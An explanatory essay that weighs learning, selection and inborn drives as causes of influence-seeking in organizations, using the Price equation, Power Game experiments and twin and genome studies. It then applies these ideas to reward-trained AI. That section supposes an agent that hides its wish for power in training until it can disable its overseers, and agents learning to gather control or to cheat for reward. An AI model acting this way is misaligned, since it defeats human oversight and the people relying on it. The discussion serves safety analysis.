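# Why people in organizations gather influence: learning, selection or inborn drives, and what follows for AI trained by reward

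## Three explanations of why people in organizations gather influence

People in organizations often gain more influence than their jobs require, in the form of extra staff, more money to spend and a say in more decisions. There are three common explanations. Under the *learning explanation*, people seek influence because they were rewarded for tactics that gained it, and so repeated them. Under the *selection explanation*, organizations attract or promote people who already sought influence, so the top of an organization is full of them. Under the *prior drive* explanation, people bring a wish for power or status with them to work, whether it came from evolution or upbringing. Which explanation is right now also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because companies train AI systems by rewarding them for success, and these systems have no evolutionary history of their own.

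Suppose a manager joins a company to run a purchasing office of six people. Fifteen years later the office buys about as much as it did when she came, but she has forty staff, a budget she never fully spends, and seats on committees that decide matters unrelated to purchasing.

A manager who keeps expanding her team may have learned to do so. She may have arrived with no particular taste for control, then asked for two extra posts one year, got them, and noticed that colleagues answered her messages faster and that her bonus went up. She asked again the next year. Another explanation is selection, in which she may not have changed at all. She argued for a bigger team in her first month, as did a few of the dozen others who started with her, and the company promoted those few. The ones who never asked still run offices of six, and nobody talks about them. A third explanation is an inborn drive.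 She may have wanted to be in charge even at school, and would have gathered influence in a charity or a choir too, with or without encouragement.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1950), in his Nobel lecture *What Desires Are Politically Important?*, treated love of power as an inborn drive. He ranked it above acquisitiveness, rivalry and vanity, and thought that only omnipotence could satisfy it completely. But he also held that experiencing power greatly increases the love of it, which sounds like learning. His example was well-to-do ladies before 1914, whose pleasure in ordering servants about grew with age. Russell (1938) had described selection in an earlier book, *Power*, where he argued that larger organizations give their executives more power over ordinary members, and that exceptionally power-loving people welcome this as an opportunity. He supported these claims with anecdotes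 and arguments, and the anecdotes fit more than one explanation. For example, the ladies may have grown more domineering only because nobody was left in the household to restrain them.

### What counts as influence-seeking

*Influence-seeking* here means acting to gain or keep control over people, resources or decisions, whether or not that control is used selfishly. The purchasing manager could use her forty staff to get cheaper medicines for a hospital or to find jobs for her cousins, and she would have sought the same amount of influence either way. Many studies of power measure selfish use, such as whether people in charge keep more of the money, cheat or ignore what others want. These studies are only indirect evidence about why people seek influence, because leaders can take a large share of the money without trying to gain more control, and can hoard decisions without taking any money.

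Russell's purest example of love of power was Baron Holstein, who was also penniless. By Russell's account, Holstein controlled German foreign policy from 1890 to 1906, yet he lived in a slum, refused invitations to court, and used blackmail only to impose the policy he preferred. Russell added that a reformer may love power as strongly as a despot does.

Researchers also have to decide how much influence is more than enough. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of communities of AI agents, counts an action as power-seeking when its main aim is control or surplus resources beyond what short-term survival requires. It counts attacking another agent to avoid starving as self-preservation. In an office, the corresponding threshold is what the job requires. People will disagree about where that threshold is, but comparing people who hold the same job avoids some of the disagreement.

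### Two rivals that any test must exclude

Some influence-seeking can be explained without learning, selection or inborn drives. A *position effect* is a change in behaviour caused by the options and incentives of a post, while the holder's motives stay the same. For example, a company might prompt every head of department to request staff on the annual budget form, and tie managers' pay to headcount. Almost anyone in the purchasing manager's job would then ask for staff, and she would stop asking when she left it. Comparing managers with their subordinates cannot distinguish a position effect from learning, because in both cases people seek more influence after promotion than before. Watching people after they step down can help separate the two, as can offering leaders and non-leaders the same choice in a setting unrelated to the post.

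The other rival explanation is *instrumental reasoning*, in which a person works out that influence would help with some other goal and seeks it for that reason. Russell (1938), in *The Ethics of Power*, a chapter of the same book, observed that any desire we cannot satisfy at once makes us wish for the ability to satisfy it. He wrote, "If you love your neighbour, you will wish for power to make him happy." Someone who wants power as a means starts from another desire and looks for a position from which to achieve it, whereas someone who wants power as an end chooses goals by how likely they are to bring power, like the politician who adopts whichever programme promises personal success.

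One way to separate the two may be to take away the other goal and see whether the person still seeks control. Evaluators of AI systems use the same contrast in their tests. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), one task consists of multiple-choice questions about power in scenarios with no obvious job to do, and another has the model act as an agent with a job that power would help it finish.

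### Where the explanations disagree

In an ordinary company, all five accounts predict that powerful people will seek more power. Their predictions differ when a lottery fills the leadership posts, when luck decides whether a person's bid for influence succeeds, or when influence brings its holder nothing. Researchers call filling posts by lottery *random assignment*. Because chance hands out the roles, the people who get them differ beforehand from those who don't only by luck.

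| | A lottery picks the leaders | Luck decides who succeeds | Influence brings no benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | No gap between leaders and others on the first day; one opens as leaders collect rewards | Lucky winners go on to seek more influence than unlucky losers | The behaviour fades with experience |
| Selection | No gap, early or late | Winning changes nobody | No prediction without knowing which trait the organization favoured |
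| Prior drive | No gap; those who wanted influence beforehand pursue it hardest, in or out of the post | Winners and losers carry on as before | People still seek influence, and give something up to get it |
| Position effect | A gap at once, which closes when leaders step down | Winners change only if winning gives them new options | The behaviour stops when the incentives stop |
| Instrumental reasoning | A gap only if the post gives leaders a new use for influence | Winners change only if they conclude that bids like theirs work | The behaviour stops once the person sees that it is useless |

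As the first column shows, the three main explanations answer slightly different questions. Learning explains how a person changes, selection explains how people at the top differ from everyone else, and a prior drive explains the level from which they all start. So a prior drive alone gives no reason to expect bosses to differ from their staff. If leaders picked by lottery want influence no more than the people who lost the draw, that counts against the idea that power changes people, but it leaves open whether everyone wanted influence to begin with.

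Lucky wins are the most direct test of the learning explanation, because reward strengthens whatever behaviour came before it, whether or not that behaviour caused the reward. If the purchasing manager got her two posts only because the finance director was on leave, the reward should still make her readier to ask next time, while careful reasoning would not if she knew about the director's absence. But people seldom know that they won by luck, and a lucky win usually leaves the winner with money, a title or staff. The test works only where winners and losers have similar options afterwards, or where researchers can account for the difference.

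It is hard to design a situation in which influence brings no benefit. A person may enjoy the praise, feel safer, or find deciding more interesting than obeying. Habits also outlast the rewards that formed them, so researchers cannot tell from a single choice in a laboratory whether a person has a drive or a habit that has not yet faded. A drive that someone brings to the laboratory may itself have come from earlier learning. In the theory of needs that the psychologist David McClelland developed in the 1960s, life experience and culture shape how much a person wants power. There is a separate dispute about whether genes can encode a desire for something so abstract.

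### The Price equation as bookkeeping

George Price was a chemist and science journalist who turned to evolutionary theory in London. The equation that bears his name splits the change in the average of any trait into a part that comes from who made it into the later group and a part that comes from change in those who did. As Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, points out, it applies well outside biology. For promotions it reads

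$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{E(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here $z$ is a person's score for influence-seeking, $w$ is the chance that the company promotes that person, $\bar{w}$ is the average chance, and $\Delta z$ is how much the person's score changes afterwards. E is the average over all candidates. Cov, the covariance, is positive when people with higher scores tend to have better chances. In biology, the later group consists of offspring. The model in *Behavioral selection in structured populations* instead treats each individual as their own offspring, so "fitness" becomes the probability of still being there in the later period. In this case, the later group is the people who were promoted, so fitness is the chance of promotion.

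The equation follows from the definitions. The average score among the promoted, after their scores change, is $E(w(z+\Delta z))/\bar{w}$. Subtracting the original average $E(z)$ gives the result, because $E(wz) - \bar{w}E(z)$ is the covariance of $w$ and $z$.

For example, a company might have 100 managers, of whom 20 score 8 for influence-seeking and 80 score 3, for an average of 4. It promotes 30% of the high scorers and 10% of the low scorers, or 6 and 8 people. The 14 promoted managers average (6 × 8 + 8 × 3)/14, or 5.14, before any of them has changed. After promotion, each learns to seek a little more influence and gains one point, which raises their average to 6.14.

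The equation gives the same figures. The average of $wz$ is 0.72, and the average chance of promotion times the average score is 0.14 × 4 = 0.56. The covariance is therefore 0.16, and dividing it by 0.14 gives selection's contribution, 1.14. Learning contributes exactly 1. The remaining 4 points are the average candidate's starting score. They need not reflect anything inborn, or even a drive, because they include every habit the managers had picked up before the count began.

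Selection also depends on how much people already differed, which an average doesn't show. Price showed, as Gardner explains, that the covariance equals the slope of $w$ against $z$ multiplied by the variance of $z$, a measure of how widely the scores spread. In the example, each extra point raises the chance of promotion by 0.04 and the variance is 4, so the covariance is again 0.16. If all 100 managers had scored 4, the variance would have been zero, and no promotion rule could have raised the average, however strongly it favored ambition.

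Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, call this kind of process subset selection. Their examples are reindeer that survive a wolverine and firms that survive a shakeout. Each round removes some of the existing variation and adds none, so the process eventually stops, and it cannot explain where the variation came from. The same arithmetic applies to managers, although those passed over only drop out of the group at the top. If the company keeps promoting high scorers at three times the rate of low scorers, and nobody learns anything, the average score among those who remain rises from 5.14 to 6.46 to 7.35 but can never pass 8, the highest starting score. If executives seek more influence than the keenest candidate ever did, promotion alone does not explain it.

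However, the equation is an identity and predicts nothing. Critics have compared it to a footballer who says the team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to hear exactly this, and defends the equation as a definition of selection. It does seem to define selection, but a definition does not identify causes. Frank (2026) makes the general point in *Causal attribution by the chain rule* that such splits only describe change, and need further assumptions to have a causal meaning.

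In the manager example, both terms need such assumptions. The company may not be selecting for influence-seeking at all. It may promote people who work long hours, who also happen to want bigger teams. *Natural Selection beyond Life?* notes that chance can also inflate the covariance. If the company had picked its 14 names at random, it would still have picked six or more of the twenty high scorers about 3% of the time, and chance has a larger effect in a smaller firm. Hodgson and Knudsen reserve the word "sorting" for observed differences in survival whose cause nobody has yet identified, as when some of a herd have died and either a wolverine or an avalanche could have killed them.

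The other term, $\Delta z$, is harder to interpret because it includes everything that changes people after promotion. The one point labelled "learning" above could equally be an effect of the position, or of fourteen people working out how to use their new authority. To separate these causes, researchers need scores from before the promotion, promotions assigned by lottery, or observations of people after they leave the position.

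### How the three can combine

The 4, the 1.14 and the 1 all sit in one total, and there is no reason why only one explanation should be true. They may even depend on each other. Borgstede (2021), in *Why Do Individuals Seek Information?*, sets out a model in which evolution determines what works as a reward, and learning then finds the behaviour that brings it. The model splits the Price equation a second time, within each individual:

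$$w_i\,\Delta b_i = \beta_{wp}\,\mathrm{Cov}_j(p_{ij}, b_{ij}) + \delta$$

The left side is the change in how much time individual $i$ spends on behaviour $b$, weighted by that individual's fitness, $w_i$. On the right, the covariance is taken over separate occasions $j$ and measures whether more of the behaviour goes with more of the reward $p$. The factor $\beta_{wp}$ is how strongly that reward predicts evolutionary fitness, and $\delta$ collects all other influences. Individuals shift towards whatever has gone together with reward, and shift faster when the reward has mattered more for survival and reproduction. The standard example is a pigeon that pecks a key and gets a food pellet. *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* describes the pellet as selecting pecking over the other things the same bird might do.

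The manager could learn in the same way as the pigeon. If more people defer to her in weeks when she spends more time on committees, and human beings find deference from others rewarding for evolutionary reasons, she will drift towards committees, even though she inherited no specific tendency to join them. The reward would come from evolution and the tactic from learning, and the company could then promote her over a colleague who never learned it. This is a model, not a finding about managers, but it shows that evidence for learning is not automatically evidence against evolution. Many observations that seem to support an inborn wish for influence would also fit the much weaker claim that people have an inborn liking for approval, from which they learn to seek influence.

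### Reinforcement learning, and why the answer matters for AI

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, and the training system returns a number, called the reward. For an agent that writes software, the reward might be the number of tests its code passes. An algorithm then adjusts the agent's parameters, the many internal numbers that determine its behaviour, so that actions followed by high reward become more likely in similar situations. This cycle repeats many times. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a circuit inside an agent that makes it grab trash when trash is near. If grabbing trash leads to high reward, training strengthens that circuit. The agent doesn't have to want the reward, or know that there is one, for this to happen.

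This looks like pure learning, but an agent rarely starts from nothing. A language model first goes through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict large amounts of mostly human text, and this still influences its later behaviour in many ways. RL can also strengthen only behaviour that the agent tries. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, many current models probably finish training without some kinds of cheating that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them. Developers then test the trained models and choose which version to release. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) accordingly models AI development with search, learning and selection as separate steps, though finding out what corresponds to each explanation in the training of real models partly requires measurement.

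If people gather influence only because evolution gave them a taste for it, we can learn little from their careers about an AI agent that didn't evolve that taste, except to the extent that the agent picks it up from human text. If reward for success is enough, an agent without the taste could still learn to gather influence by finding that control over files, budgets or other agents tends to precede a high score. If instrumental reasoning is enough, a goal and some ability to plan would lead an agent to seek influence even if training had never rewarded it.

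The follow-up essay *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that agents with very different motives can act identically in training and then diverge in deployment. An agent that asks for wider permissions because this has raised its scores on programming tasks will probably keep asking in programming tasks. An agent that wants long-run power might ask for nothing until it could disable the people overseeing it. Developers can discourage the first agent's requests by changing what they reward, but the same change may only teach the second agent to wait.

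The same essay draws a parallel with people, some of whom seek status more than others and so chase titles and public recognition. But it adds that much of human motivation comes from culture rather than from selection among our ancestors, and that AI systems that remember, communicate and reflect on their own aims may likewise keep acquiring motives after training.

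## People who pay for control over others: laboratory tests of a taste for power

People who want influence only for what it brings them should refuse to pay for influence that brings them nothing. This is hard to test in an office, where a bigger team nearly always comes with other benefits. In a laboratory, economists can remove the salary, the promotion and the audience, leaving only the control. Pikulina and Tergiman (2019) did this in *Preferences for Power*, using a game in which a player can give up some of her own earnings to decide what a stranger earns.

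### The Power Game

The game has two kinds of player, A and B, and only A makes decisions. If A buys nothing, both earn $12.30. A can instead pay for the right to set B's earnings anywhere from zero to $16.30. If the price is $1, A keeps $11.30 whatever amount she chooses for B. In nine of the ten rounds, the price ranged from zero to $2 in steps of 25 cents. In the last round, A received 25 cents for setting B's earnings.

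The players were 288 undergraduates at Pennsylvania State University. Everyone decided as if they were player A and never learned whether they were. One randomly drawn decision counted for payment. When the right to choose was free, 81% took it. About 64% paid for it at least once, and 8% bought it at every price, including $2.

Players may have bought power only to get a particular result for B. A generous player might pay a dollar so that B gets $16.30, and a spiteful one so that B gets nothing. To test this, Pikulina and Tergiman added a second part to the game, which offered players the same results at the same prices but without the right to set B's payoff. Someone who had paid $1 and given B $3 now faced two fixed options: $11.30 for herself and $3 for B, or $12.30 each. She should pick the first option again if she had wanted B to end up with $3, but she has no reason to give up the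 dollar if she had paid because she enjoyed choosing. In 55% of the cases where players had paid for power, they now kept the money.

Pikulina and Tergiman then classified the players by the highest price they accepted in each part. The shares below cover the 178 players who consistently bought up to some price and refused above it.

| Highest price paid for the right to choose | Highest price paid for the same result without it | Interpretation | Share |
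|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Cares only about own earnings | 47.8% |
| Something | Nothing | Values power, indifferent to B's earnings | 27.5% |
| Something | The same | Cares about B's earnings, indifferent to power | 11.2% |
| Something | Less, but still something | Values power and cares about B's earnings | 4.5% |
| Something | More | Cares about B's earnings, dislikes choosing them | 3.4% |

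Of the remaining ten players, one avoided choosing even when paid to choose, and the other nine did not fit any category. Including the inconsistent players hardly changes the main figure, as 25.3% of all 288 players valued power alone.

The players who valued power alone would pay $1.08 for it on average, or about 9% of the $12.30 they could have kept. They didn't seem to care much how they used it. They gave B $9.91 on average, less than B would have had if they had bought nothing, and the amounts varied a lot from round to round. Players who cared about B's earnings gave $16.04 on average, and nearly all of them gave the maximum every time. When everyone played the first part again at the end of the session, 82% of those who had valued power alone fell into the same category, but only a third of these gave B the same amounts as before.

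### Looking for a hidden benefit

Players could still be buying power as a means to some other goal. That goal can't be money, because buying power lowers A's earnings by a known amount and B can't repay her. It also can't be a later advantage, because Pikulina and Tergiman told the players that no decision would affect what they could earn from any other.

Reputation is a less obvious explanation, but the experimenters guarded against it. Players who declined to buy had to type a few meaningless characters, so that nobody could tell from a neighbour's typing who had bought. The session also began with a lottery task that could pay anything from nothing to $16.30. A player who left with $16.30 therefore couldn't tell whether it came from a generous stranger or from luck, so player A could expect no gratitude, even unspoken.

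Boredom or a general liking for having options could still explain the purchases. In an earlier version of the experiment, with 292 students, those who declined to buy had to set their own earnings, so everyone had something consequential to do. A substantial share still bought power. To test the liking for options, Pikulina and Tergiman replaced B with a charity and left the range of amounts unchanged. Only 2 of 50 consistent players then paid just to be able to choose. In another variation, buying meant that a computer would pick B's earnings at random, and 1 of 47 bought. A third variation capped B's earnings at $12.30, so A could no longer be generous, and 10 of 48 still paid, though only 60 cents on average.

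These groups are small, but a fall from more than a quarter to 4% or 2% is too large to put down to chance. It also shows that the taste is fairly narrow, since these players wanted to decide what happened to a person but showed little interest in the same control over a charity's money. The Power Game may help explain why the purchasing manager wants forty staff, but it is much less useful for explaining why she wants a budget she never fully spends.

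### Who buys power, and how much

In the Power Game, players either bought the whole range of choices or none. Gidseg (2025), in *The Allures of Power*, let 193 students at the University of Arizona decide how much power to buy. Both players again started with $12.30, and player A could spend up to $2. Each dollar she spent widened the range from which she could choose B's earnings, at a rate that changed over eleven rounds. At the most generous rate, $4 in each direction per dollar, spending 50 cents let her raise or lower B's earnings by up to $2. In three rounds she could only raise them, and in another three only lower them.

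Gidseg sorted the students into four types by what they did. "Selfish" students bought power once at most. The other three types bought it more than once. "Benevolent" students sometimes raised their partner's earnings but never lowered them, "malevolent" students did the reverse, and "capricious" students did both. The last two columns of the table show each type's response to price, measured as how many more dollars of range it bought when each dollar spent bought one more dollar of movement up, or down.

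| Type | Share | Average spending per round | Average change in partner's earnings | Extra range when raising gets cheaper | Extra range when lowering gets cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capricious | 37% | $0.93 | +$0.40 | $1.34 | $1.26 |
| Benevolent | 28% | $0.56 | +$0.89 | $1.59 | $1.00 |
| Selfish | 24% | $0.03 | +$0.08 | $0.21 | $0.22 |
| Malevolent | 10% | $0.85 | −$1.11 | $0.91 | $1.49 |

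Every type except the selfish bought significantly more power when it was cheaper. This is partly because the same 50 cents buys a wider range at a better rate, so the amount spent is a stricter test. Across all students, spending rose by about 12 cents a round for each extra dollar of upward movement on offer, but by only 3 cents for each extra dollar of downward movement, an increase that didn't meet Gidseg's threshold for significance. So students spent more on cheaper power mainly when they could use it to help.

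Gidseg also had the students play for worthless points. Benevolent students bought about as much power over their partner's points as over their partner's money, and in both games they bought more room to raise than to lower. They apparently liked being able to do someone a favour even when it was worthless. Malevolent students bought more room to lower than to raise when playing for money, but the difference was not significant for points. Those who had played for money first also bought much less power over points, which suggests that they partly wanted their partners to earn less. But their spite was weak, since they turned down the same reduction at least 97% of the time when Gidseg offered it as a fixed option at the same price.

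The capricious students are the best evidence that people value power for itself. In more than 40% of their purchases, they paid for a wider range than they used, compared with around 16% for benevolent students. If a student pays to be able to raise her partner's earnings by $2 and then raises them by only $1, she has wasted money unless she likes having the option she didn't use.

The size of the capricious group may be overstated, however. Six of the eleven rounds allowed movement in only one direction, so a student who regularly bought power and used it in whatever way the round allowed would have counted as capricious. A round also ended at once for anyone who spent nothing, so some students may have bought power just to have something to do. Pikulina and Tergiman had guarded against this possibility.

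The taste for power is also hard to measure. A student who buys power for its own sake should also buy it over worthless points, and should turn down the same result when it comes without the power. These are two of Gidseg's tests, but purchases that passed one were no more likely to pass the other. Students who often passed one did tend to pass the other more often, but the correlation was only 0.25. Gidseg's explanation is that the first test requires a taste for power strong enough to justify the purchase alone, whereas the second requires only that the student's interest in the result be too weak to justify it. That seems right, but it means the share of people said to value power for itself depends a good deal on the test.

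### Control over others, or over one's own life

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, had already shown that people value the right to decide beyond the money it earns them, which helps to explain why they delegate less than they profitably could. But in that experiment, a person who kept the right to decide both determined another person's earnings and avoided having that person determine hers. Bartling and colleagues acknowledged that their design could not separate the two. The premium they measured therefore covers both power and independence, while the 9% in the Power Game is a price for power alone.

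The distinction matters because people may want high positions for the independence they bring. *Power Corrupts, but Control Does Not* (Cislak, Cichocka and colleagues, 2018) argues that people seek such positions to control their own lives, not to influence others. On this view, the purchasing manager may have built up her department because the head of a large department can set her own hours and say no to the finance director. Her colleagues would see someone hungry for power, but she would be seeking influence as a means to independence, either because she had worked out that it helps or because it had helped before.

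Cislak and colleagues asked 1,795 people in Poland and the United States how much power they had over others and how much control they had over their own lives. People with more of one tended to have more of the other, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.47, and in the survey that compared ranks, senior managers reported more of both than junior staff. But power over others was associated with more aggression or readiness to exploit people, and personal control with less. This is good evidence that power and personal control are distinct but tend to come with the same jobs. It doesn't show which one people took the jobs for, because respondents reported what they had, not what they had wanted. Cislak and colleagues rely on earlier research for their claim about motives. *Power and Choice* proposes a related idea, that power over others and freedom of choice both satisfy a need for personal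 control, so people who lack one will want more of the other.

The Power Game can separate the two motives. A's earnings depend only on her own decision, whether or not she buys power, so buying it gives her no extra independence. Gidseg removed independence from the decision in the same way, and many students still bought power. Almost no players paid to choose a charity's earnings, which is evidence against another version of the personal-control view, that people buy power because making any choice gives them a feeling of control.

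So a desire for independence can't account for everyone who seeks power over others, but it could still be the more common reason for wanting a promotion. Nearly half of the consistent players in the Power Game paid nothing to control a stranger's earnings, and many of them may later want senior jobs because they dislike having a boss. In an experiment by Owens, Grossman and Fackler, which Pikulina and Tergiman discuss, people deciding only about their own money preferred to bet on their own quiz performance rather than a partner's. To compare the strength of the two motives, researchers would have to sell power and independence separately to the same people. As a step in this direction, Gidseg proposes studying whether people who like having options over others' outcomes also like having options over their own.

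### Is a taste for power an inherited taste?

People who value power for itself may have learned to do so rather than been born that way. Nobody is born wanting money, for example, but children learn that it brings sweets and toys, and after enough of this experience, many people like having money they have no plans to spend. Psychologists call something that has become rewarding in this way a conditioned reinforcer.

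Power could work similarly. By twenty, a student has picked the film for younger cousins, captained a team or run a club, and has also spent years subject to other people's decisions. When she was the one deciding, she usually got her way, and often some thanks or deference too. Eventually, deciding for others might feel good even when it brings her none of these benefits. She would then buy power in the Power Game and keep her money in the second part, just as someone who had inherited the taste would. Pikulina and Tergiman found evidence of a prior drive, but their experiment can't show where the players got it.

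A learned taste for power should fade once the rewards stop, but in the Power Game it barely did. Players who valued power alone in both rounds of testing would pay $1.24 for it in the first round and $1.17 in the second. However, they didn't learn the results until the session ended, so they had little chance to discover that their power brought them nothing. An hour is also very short compared with twenty years of learning. A better test would last for weeks and show people what their purchases had achieved.

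Gidseg told some students that their partner would see the instructions and the choice, and others that their partner would learn only that someone had influenced the payment. The two groups bought similar amounts of power. If students had learned to like power because it brings thanks and deference, they should have bought more when their partner would know who made the decision. The result counts a little against a taste learned from deference, but equally against an evolved wish for status in other people's eyes. With only about sixty students in each group, a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

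Testing children would give better evidence. If children with little experience of being in charge gave up sweets to decide what another child gets, that would support the view that a taste for power is inherited. If only older children did so, the result would be harder to interpret, because some inherited traits, such as sexual desire, appear late. Nobody seems to have tried the Power Game with young children.

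Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025), in *Who wants Power?*, measured the taste for power in samples of the general population in six countries. They found it there too, with large differences between individuals, so it isn't limited to American undergraduates. This doesn't show whether people learn the taste or inherit it, because people in charge get their way more often than others in most societies, and people there could learn to enjoy being in charge. It would be more informative to know whether the taste is weaker where leaders have heavy duties and get little in return.

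Cislak and colleagues describe the need for personal control as innate. They take this view from earlier psychologists, and surveys of adults can't test it. If they are right, people might inherit only a general wish to run their own lives, and learn from experience that power over others helps them do so. Twin studies can investigate whether genes help explain why some people want power more than others. Even if genes do, they may act through this general wish.

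The remaining possibility is to study people who have rarely had power. Neither Pikulina and Tergiman nor Gidseg recorded how often their players had been in charge of anyone, and Gomez Martinez writes in *Measuring Intrinsic Preferences for Power* that researchers know very little about preferences for power in general. Comparing bosses with lifelong subordinates wouldn't separate learning from selection, but random assignment would. Researchers could put some people in charge of a group for a few months, with the usual benefits, leave others as ordinary members, and then have everyone play the Power Game with strangers. If the former leaders paid more for control over others, learning would have strengthened their taste for power, whatever they had inherited.

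## Twins, genes and leadership: is the wish for power inborn?

In laboratory games, some people will pay to control a stranger's earnings, but these games can't show whether they inherited that taste. Twin studies can help. If genes affect who ends up in charge, identical twins should have more similar careers than fraternal twins, and several studies have found that they do. Nearly all of these studies counted leadership posts, though, so they didn't directly measure the wish for power, which a leader may lack and someone without a post may have.

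### How twin studies estimate heritability

*Heritability* is the share of the differences between people in a population that goes with genetic differences. To estimate it, researchers use the fact that identical twins have practically the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Spain and Harms (2014), in *A sociogenomic perspective on neuroscience in organizational behavior*, describe the standard model, which divides the differences between people into three parts. A is the part that goes with genes whose effects simply add up. C is the part that comes from anything else that makes twins alike, such as their parents or their school. E is what remains, including experiences that only one twin had and errors of measurement. If the three add up to 1, the correlations between twins should be

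$$r_{\text{identical}} = A + C \qquad\qquad r_{\text{fraternal}} = \tfrac{1}{2}A + C$$

Subtracting the second from the first leaves half of A, so A is twice the gap between the two correlations.

Suppose researchers score people by the highest post they have held, and find a correlation of 0.40 between identical twins and 0.25 between fraternal twins. Doubling the gap of 0.15 gives a genetic share (A) of 0.30, or a heritability of 30%. The shared environment (C) accounts for 0.40 − 0.30, or 0.10. The remaining 0.60 is E, which covers unshared environment and measurement error.

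The calculation assumes that a shared upbringing makes both kinds of twins equally alike. But identical twins may spend more time together, or follow each other into the same firm, and part of the gap would then not be due to genes. The formula doubles the gap, so it also doubles any error in it. If closer contact had added 0.05 to the identical twins' correlation in the example, the true heritability would be 20%.

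The 30% figure also describes a population. Spain and Harms stress that it doesn't mean 30% of any one manager's rank comes from her genes, or that training can't change who leads.

### Estimates from twins

In *The determinants of leadership role occupancy*, Arvey, Rotundo and colleagues (2006) analyzed survey replies from 119 identical and 94 fraternal pairs of male twins, born in Minnesota between 1961 and 1964. The men, then about 37, listed the positions they had held, from work group leader up to president, and the professional associations in which they had played a leading role. The researchers combined these answers into one score and estimated its heritability at 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from 14% to 44%. They found no sign that growing up in the same family made brothers' scores more alike, although with 213 pairs they could easily have missed a small effect.

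The other 70% includes errors in the score as well as the effects of experience. Arvey and colleagues estimated the score's reliability at 0.55 or more, so perhaps only 55% of the variation was real. In that case, genes would account for 0.30/0.55, or just over half, of the real variation.

Other samples gave broadly similar figures. Arvey, Zhang and colleagues reported 32% for female twins in *Developmental and Genetic Determinants of Leadership Role Occupancy Among Women*. Earlier experiences at work and in the family were both associated with holding leadership posts, but Spain and Harms report that only work experience still was after the analysis controlled for genes. De Neve, Mikhaylov and colleagues (2013) estimated 24% in *Born to lead?*, using a study that follows American adolescents into adulthood. The paper's 2010 draft used 560 twin pairs and measured whether people supervised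 others at work. The highest figure, 39%, comes from *The Determinants of Leadership*, an undated working paper by Arvey, Rotundo and colleagues.

### Estimates from DNA

A genome-wide association study looks for genetic influences on a trait without needing twins. Researchers test millions of places where people's DNA commonly differs, checking at each one whether people with a particular variant are more likely to have the trait. *Genetics, leadership position, and well-being* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of this kind on 248,640 people of European ancestry in UK Biobank, a British health study. The researchers used occupation codes to identify leaders, whom they defined as people in jobs that involve managing subordinates. These were 17% of the sample.

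Only one variant was reliably linked to holding such a job, and eight others to a score for how much management a person's occupation requires. None of the nine is in CHRNB3, the gene where De Neve and colleagues had reported a variant linked to supervising others. They had replicated the link in a second sample, but an effect large enough to detect in a few thousand people should have been obvious in a quarter of a million.

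Because each variant has such a small effect, Song and colleagues estimated how much all the common variants together contribute to differences in leadership, without identifying them individually. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so a variant with many such neighbours carries information about a longer stretch of DNA. If thousands of variants each have a slight effect, those with more of these neighbours should have stronger links to leadership on average. The researchers calculated the combined contribution from how steeply the links strengthen as the number of neighbours rises, and estimated it at between 3% and 9%.

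| Study | Sample | Measure of leadership | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arvey and colleagues, men | 213 twin pairs | Posts held and roles in professional associations | 30% |
| Arvey and colleagues, women | 214 identical and 178 fraternal twins | Leadership roles held | 32% |
| De Neve and colleagues | 560 twin pairs in the 2010 draft | Supervising others at work | 24% |
| Song and colleagues | 248,640 people, mostly unrelated | Occupation that involves managing subordinates | 3–9% |

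These variants are too weakly linked to leadership to identify future managers. Song and colleagues combined them into a score for each person in a separate sample. The fifth of people with the highest scores had 1.22 times the odds of holding a leadership post compared with the lowest fifth. If 16% of the lowest fifth were leaders, about 19% of the highest fifth would be.

### Why the two kinds of estimate differ

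Part of the gap arises because the DNA study covered less genetic variation than twin studies do. It left out variants with a frequency below 1%, and Song and colleagues mention rare variants and larger structural differences in DNA as possible reasons for their lower figure. Twin studies include the effects of both, because identical twins share them.

Genes may also work in combination. Identical twins share the whole combination, but fraternal twins often share only part of it, so they are less alike than the simple model assumes. Doubling the gap between the two correlations then exaggerates heritability. For example, suppose additive effects account for 10% of the differences, and effects that need both copies of a gene account for another 15%. Fraternal twins share half of the additive effects but only a quarter of the others. The correlations would be 0.25 for identical twins and about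 0.09 for fraternal twins, and the formula would give 32%, although genetic effects account for only 25% in total. The DNA method would pick up at most the additive 10%.

Twin estimates will also be too high if identical twins influence each other's careers more than fraternal twins do. However, Song and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underestimate heritability, and occupation codes are a crude measure because they miss anyone who leads a team without a managerial occupation. The DNA estimate could also be too high, because it compares people from different families, and the children of successful parents inherit their parents' money and contacts as well as their genetic variants.

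The true figure for additive genetic effects probably lies between the two. It is very unlikely to be zero, but there is clearly no "leadership gene".

### Wanting power and getting a post

Arvey and colleagues asked the men three questions about whether they liked to lead: whether they sought an active role in leading groups, organized other people's activities, and strove to be "in command". The answers correlated 0.33 with the posts the men had held, so the two shared only about 11% of their variation. The correlation doesn't show that ambition led to posts, because men who had spent years in charge may have come to like it.

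Most of the men had taken a personality test six years earlier. One of its scales, Social Potency, is close to what other psychologists call dominance. Its heritability was 54%, compared with 30% for holding leadership posts. Arvey and colleagues estimated the genetic correlation between the two at 0.49, which means that genes linked to dominance accounted for 24% (0.49 squared) of the genetic differences in leadership. That is about 7% of all the differences in posts (24% of 30%). The genetic overlap with leadership was larger for striving for achievement, at 42%. An inherited taste for dominance may well help people into leadership, but it seems to be a small part of the explanation.

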